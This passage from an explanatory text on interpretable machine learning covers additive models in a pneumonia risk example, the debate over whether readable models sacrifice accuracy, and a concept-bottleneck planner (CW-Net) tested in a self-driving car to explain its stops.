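The trained model would send this patient home. LIME could produce a similar list for a neural network, but that list would estimate how the network behaves near this one case, while the additive model's list is the whole calculation. A doctor who notices the asthma row can set it to zero, which corrects the term for every patient and leaves the other terms alone.

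Editing the finished model is safer than deleting the asthma column and retraining. Asthma patients often wheeze, so a model trained without the column might subtract points for wheezing instead, and that would be harder to notice.

The hospital's records include too few asthma patients who went without intensive care to determine the right number of points for asthma. Setting the points to zero is a doctor's judgement, and a positive value is probably closer to the truth. The edited model will also do slightly worse on a test set from the same hospital, because asthma patients there did survive more often. A developer who chose between the two versions by test score would therefore choose the unedited one.

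The model's readers could see that asthma lowered the score, but people who knew the hospital's policy had to explain why. The readers noticed the pattern only because it contradicted what doctors already knew. If the same records had made an obscure blood value look protective, its curve would have been just as easy to plot, and a doctor might have mistaken the pattern for a discovery.

### Is there a price in accuracy?

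Additive models suit tables of measurements, in which each input means something by itself, unlike a single pixel. The village's husky can stand anywhere in the photograph, so the brightness of one pixel is almost no evidence for or against a wolf, and nobody could learn much from 100,000 pixel curves. Sound recordings have the same problem. Text is a little easier because single words carry meaning, but an additive model loses most of what depends on their order.

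Researchers disagree about whether readable models are less accurate on data in tables. In 2016 David Gunning, a programme manager at DARPA, the American military's research agency, showed a chart that ranked deep networks as the most accurate methods and the hardest to understand, and decision trees as the least accurate and the easiest. In *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, Rudin and Carlson reject this trade-off as a reason for using black boxes in high-stakes decisions. They think it is unclear whether such decisions ever need a black box, and complain that most people never try to build a readable model.

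Readable models are sometimes less accurate than opaque ones, but not always. In Pittsburgh the networks were more accurate than the readable rules. Dmitry Malioutov of IBM told Nautilus that he had offered an insurance company a neural network and a less accurate set of rules, and that the company chose the rules even though every percentage point mattered to it. But Caruana's additive model was about as accurate as opaque methods. It learned from the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. Given one patient who had died and one who had survived, it assigned the higher risk to the one who had died about 86 per cent of the time, compared with about 85 per cent for a random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees.

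Rudin also gives a general reason to expect results like this. If many different models fit the data equally well, at least one of them may be simple. D'Amour and colleagues' fifty ResNets show how easily many models can reach the same score, but all fifty were opaque. Rudin's argument is therefore a reason to look for a readable model, but it doesn't guarantee that people will find one. A gap in test scores can also exaggerate what users would lose by switching to a readable model, because some of an opaque model's lead may come from shortcuts such as relying on the ink marks around skin lesions.

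Zachary Lipton, then at the University of California, San Diego, objected to the demand that models be understandable. He argued that with enormous datasets, people could trust a model's record of success, and that insisting on readability might prevent it from using more features than a person could keep track of. He also said that researchers don't agree on what "interpretable" means. Panellists at a 2016 workshop agreed that an interpretable model must be simple, but disagreed about whether the simplest model is the one with the fewest features, the sharpest distinctions or the shortest program.

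### Decisions that pass through named concepts

For photographs and driving, some researchers have tried a compromise called a concept bottleneck. A network processes the raw input, but the decision depends only on a limited set of named concepts. In the village's camera, a network would turn the photograph into scores for pointed ears, snow and a collar, and a short formula would turn those scores into "wolf" or "husky". A farmer who saw that the collar score was too low could raise it and check whether the output changed.

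Researchers at MIT and Motional, an American developer of self-driving taxis, put a system of this type into a real car. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, described it in a preprint, and *Nature* published the paper in September 2026. The car's original planner worked in four steps:

1. It received a description of the scene, with the map, the route and the other road users.
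2. It generated several possible paths.
3. A network turned each path, combined with the scene, into a list of numbers, z.
4. A last layer gave each path a reward for how closely it resembled human driving, and the car followed the path with the highest reward.

The planner had learned these rewards from 80 hours of driving by human experts. The Concept-Wrapper Network, or CW-Net, replaces the last layer with two new ones:

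concept scores c = C(z)

reward = R′(c)

The researchers trained C on scenes with labels such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist", and trained R′ to choose the same paths as the original planner. They left everything before z unchanged. The published version used 130 million labelled scenes, according to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*.

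R′ receives only the concept scores, so they must help cause every choice the planner makes. A language model's written reasoning is not guaranteed to help cause the model's choices.

In simulation, CW-Net's driving scores differed from the original planner's by less than 1 per cent. But planners with similar average scores can behave differently at a particular junction. The concept scores therefore faithfully explain the decisions of a car that runs CW-Net, but they explain the original planner's decisions only where both planners make the same choice for the same reason.

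### The traffic cone

During tests on a closed course, the car kept stopping beside a traffic cone. The safety driver, who sat at the wheel ready to take over, thought the cone was causing the stops. But the dashboard showed that the score for "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked shortly before each stop, although there was no vehicle ahead.

When Kenny and colleagues took the cone away, the car stopped at the same place again. They measured the distance between the two runs' curves for the car's speed and for the concept's score. The distances were 1.12 for speed and 1.6 for the score, while randomly chosen events were more than 200 apart on average. In their other tests, too, the car tended to slow down when this score rose above 0.5.

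The car stopped again without the cone, which refuted the driver's explanation. This is weaker evidence for the alternative, because any other cause that was still present could also have stopped the car. The system's design allows a stronger test, in which researchers hold the "stopped vehicle" score at zero inside the planner and check whether it still plans to stop.

Another limitation is that the dashboard showed the driver concept scores only for the path the planner had chosen. The planner chose that path because its reward was higher than the others', so an engineer would have to compare its scores with those of the rejected paths to find out why the car stopped instead of driving on.

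In another test, the car repeatedly stopped just before a passenger pick-up and drop-off zone. The driver blamed the zone, but the active concept was "close to another vehicle". When the driver moved the car further from some parked cars and switched self-driving on again, that concept's score fell and the car set off.

### The right stop for the wrong reason

The car always stopped for a cyclist, so the driver had good reason to think the planner was taking the cyclist into account. But the score for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1 per cent. After noticing this, the driver began switching on self-driving at lower speeds.

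A later analysis showed that this caution was justified. The car's perception software had detected the cyclist, but the planner had no suitable input for cyclists and chose paths that would have hit the cyclist. A separate safety system, built from hand-written rules, overrode the planner and stopped the car.

The concept scores revealed a fault that wasn't visible in the car's behaviour, which is probably the best result in the study. But they didn't explain the stop, because its cause was outside the planner. A low score is also ambiguous, because it can mean either that the planner ignores cyclists or that the planner takes them into account but C has failed to learn the concept. Kenny and colleagues suggest in the preprint that C may have had too few training scenes with cyclists. Someone had to examine the planner's inputs to settle the matter.

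### How much did the concepts help?

Kenny and colleagues tested the three situations on 120 people online. To keep the comparison fair, they also gave the control group an explanation, but a generic one. Everyone then rated how far they agreed with the driver's original, mistaken belief. The average was 3.37 for those who had seen the concepts and 5.46 for the control group, a large difference. This shows that people will give up a wrong explanation when they see evidence for a better one, though not that they would have reacted in time on the road.

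The published paper also includes two online studies of how well people could predict the car's behaviour. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* reports that one involved nine experts from Motional and 30 other people, while the other had 99 participants and compared concepts with information about speed and steering. People predicted the car's behaviour better with the concepts, including when it did something surprising. However, a person was driving the car in the public-road recordings used for the larger study, and nobody has shown that the display prevents crashes.

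Tomov (2026), one of the researchers at Motional, acknowledges in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* that the planner was an early experimental version with "notable gaps". Those gaps gave the team faults to explain, but a better planner may fail in ways that are harder to describe with a few concepts. According to The Rundown, the project's website calls the system a proof of concept that the team tried in a limited number of scenarios with one type of planner. It also says that drivers needed time to interpret the percentages, which is a serious drawback for someone who may have to brake.

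C often detected concepts that did not apply. In the preprint's tests on new scenes, it detected a concept in an average of 77 per cent of the scenes where that concept applied, but only 23 per cent of its detections were correct. If its detection of stopped vehicles matched these averages, C would correctly detect one in 77 of every 100 scenes that had one, and falsely detect one in about 258 other scenes.

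### Why did the network detect a vehicle that wasn't there?

An explanation can be faithful to the planner even when it cites a false detection. If a false "stopped vehicle" score leads R′ to rank a path that stops higher, the score is a real cause of the stop, even though there is no stopped vehicle on the road.

But it explains only the last part of the computation. C calculates the score from z, a list of unlabelled numbers from a network as opaque as any other. Kenny and colleagues concede that CW-Net can attribute a stop to the current scene's resemblance to training scenes with stopped vehicles, but can't explain why it found that resemblance. They suggest combining CW-Net with an earlier system of theirs, which compared each situation with particular training examples, so that an engineer could at least look at the scenes the planner treated as similar.

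Even the phrase "hallucinating a stopped vehicle" may be an overstatement. People labelled whole scenes, and C learned to predict their labels from whatever z contained. If most of the scenes given this label were on narrow roads or near junctions, C could have learned to predict the label from those features. The score would then rise at an empty junction even if nothing in the network represented a vehicle. Similarly, in the village's camera, a "collar" score might really respond to gardens, because most of the dogs with collars stood in one.

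In the traffic-cone case, the car stopped in the same place with and without the cone, so the map or the route may have raised the score for "approaching stopped vehicle". Because the planner receives a description of the scene instead of raw pixels, engineers could change the map, the route and each road user separately and watch the score. If the score fell sharply when they changed the map, they would know the map had raised it and could search the training scenes for the reason.
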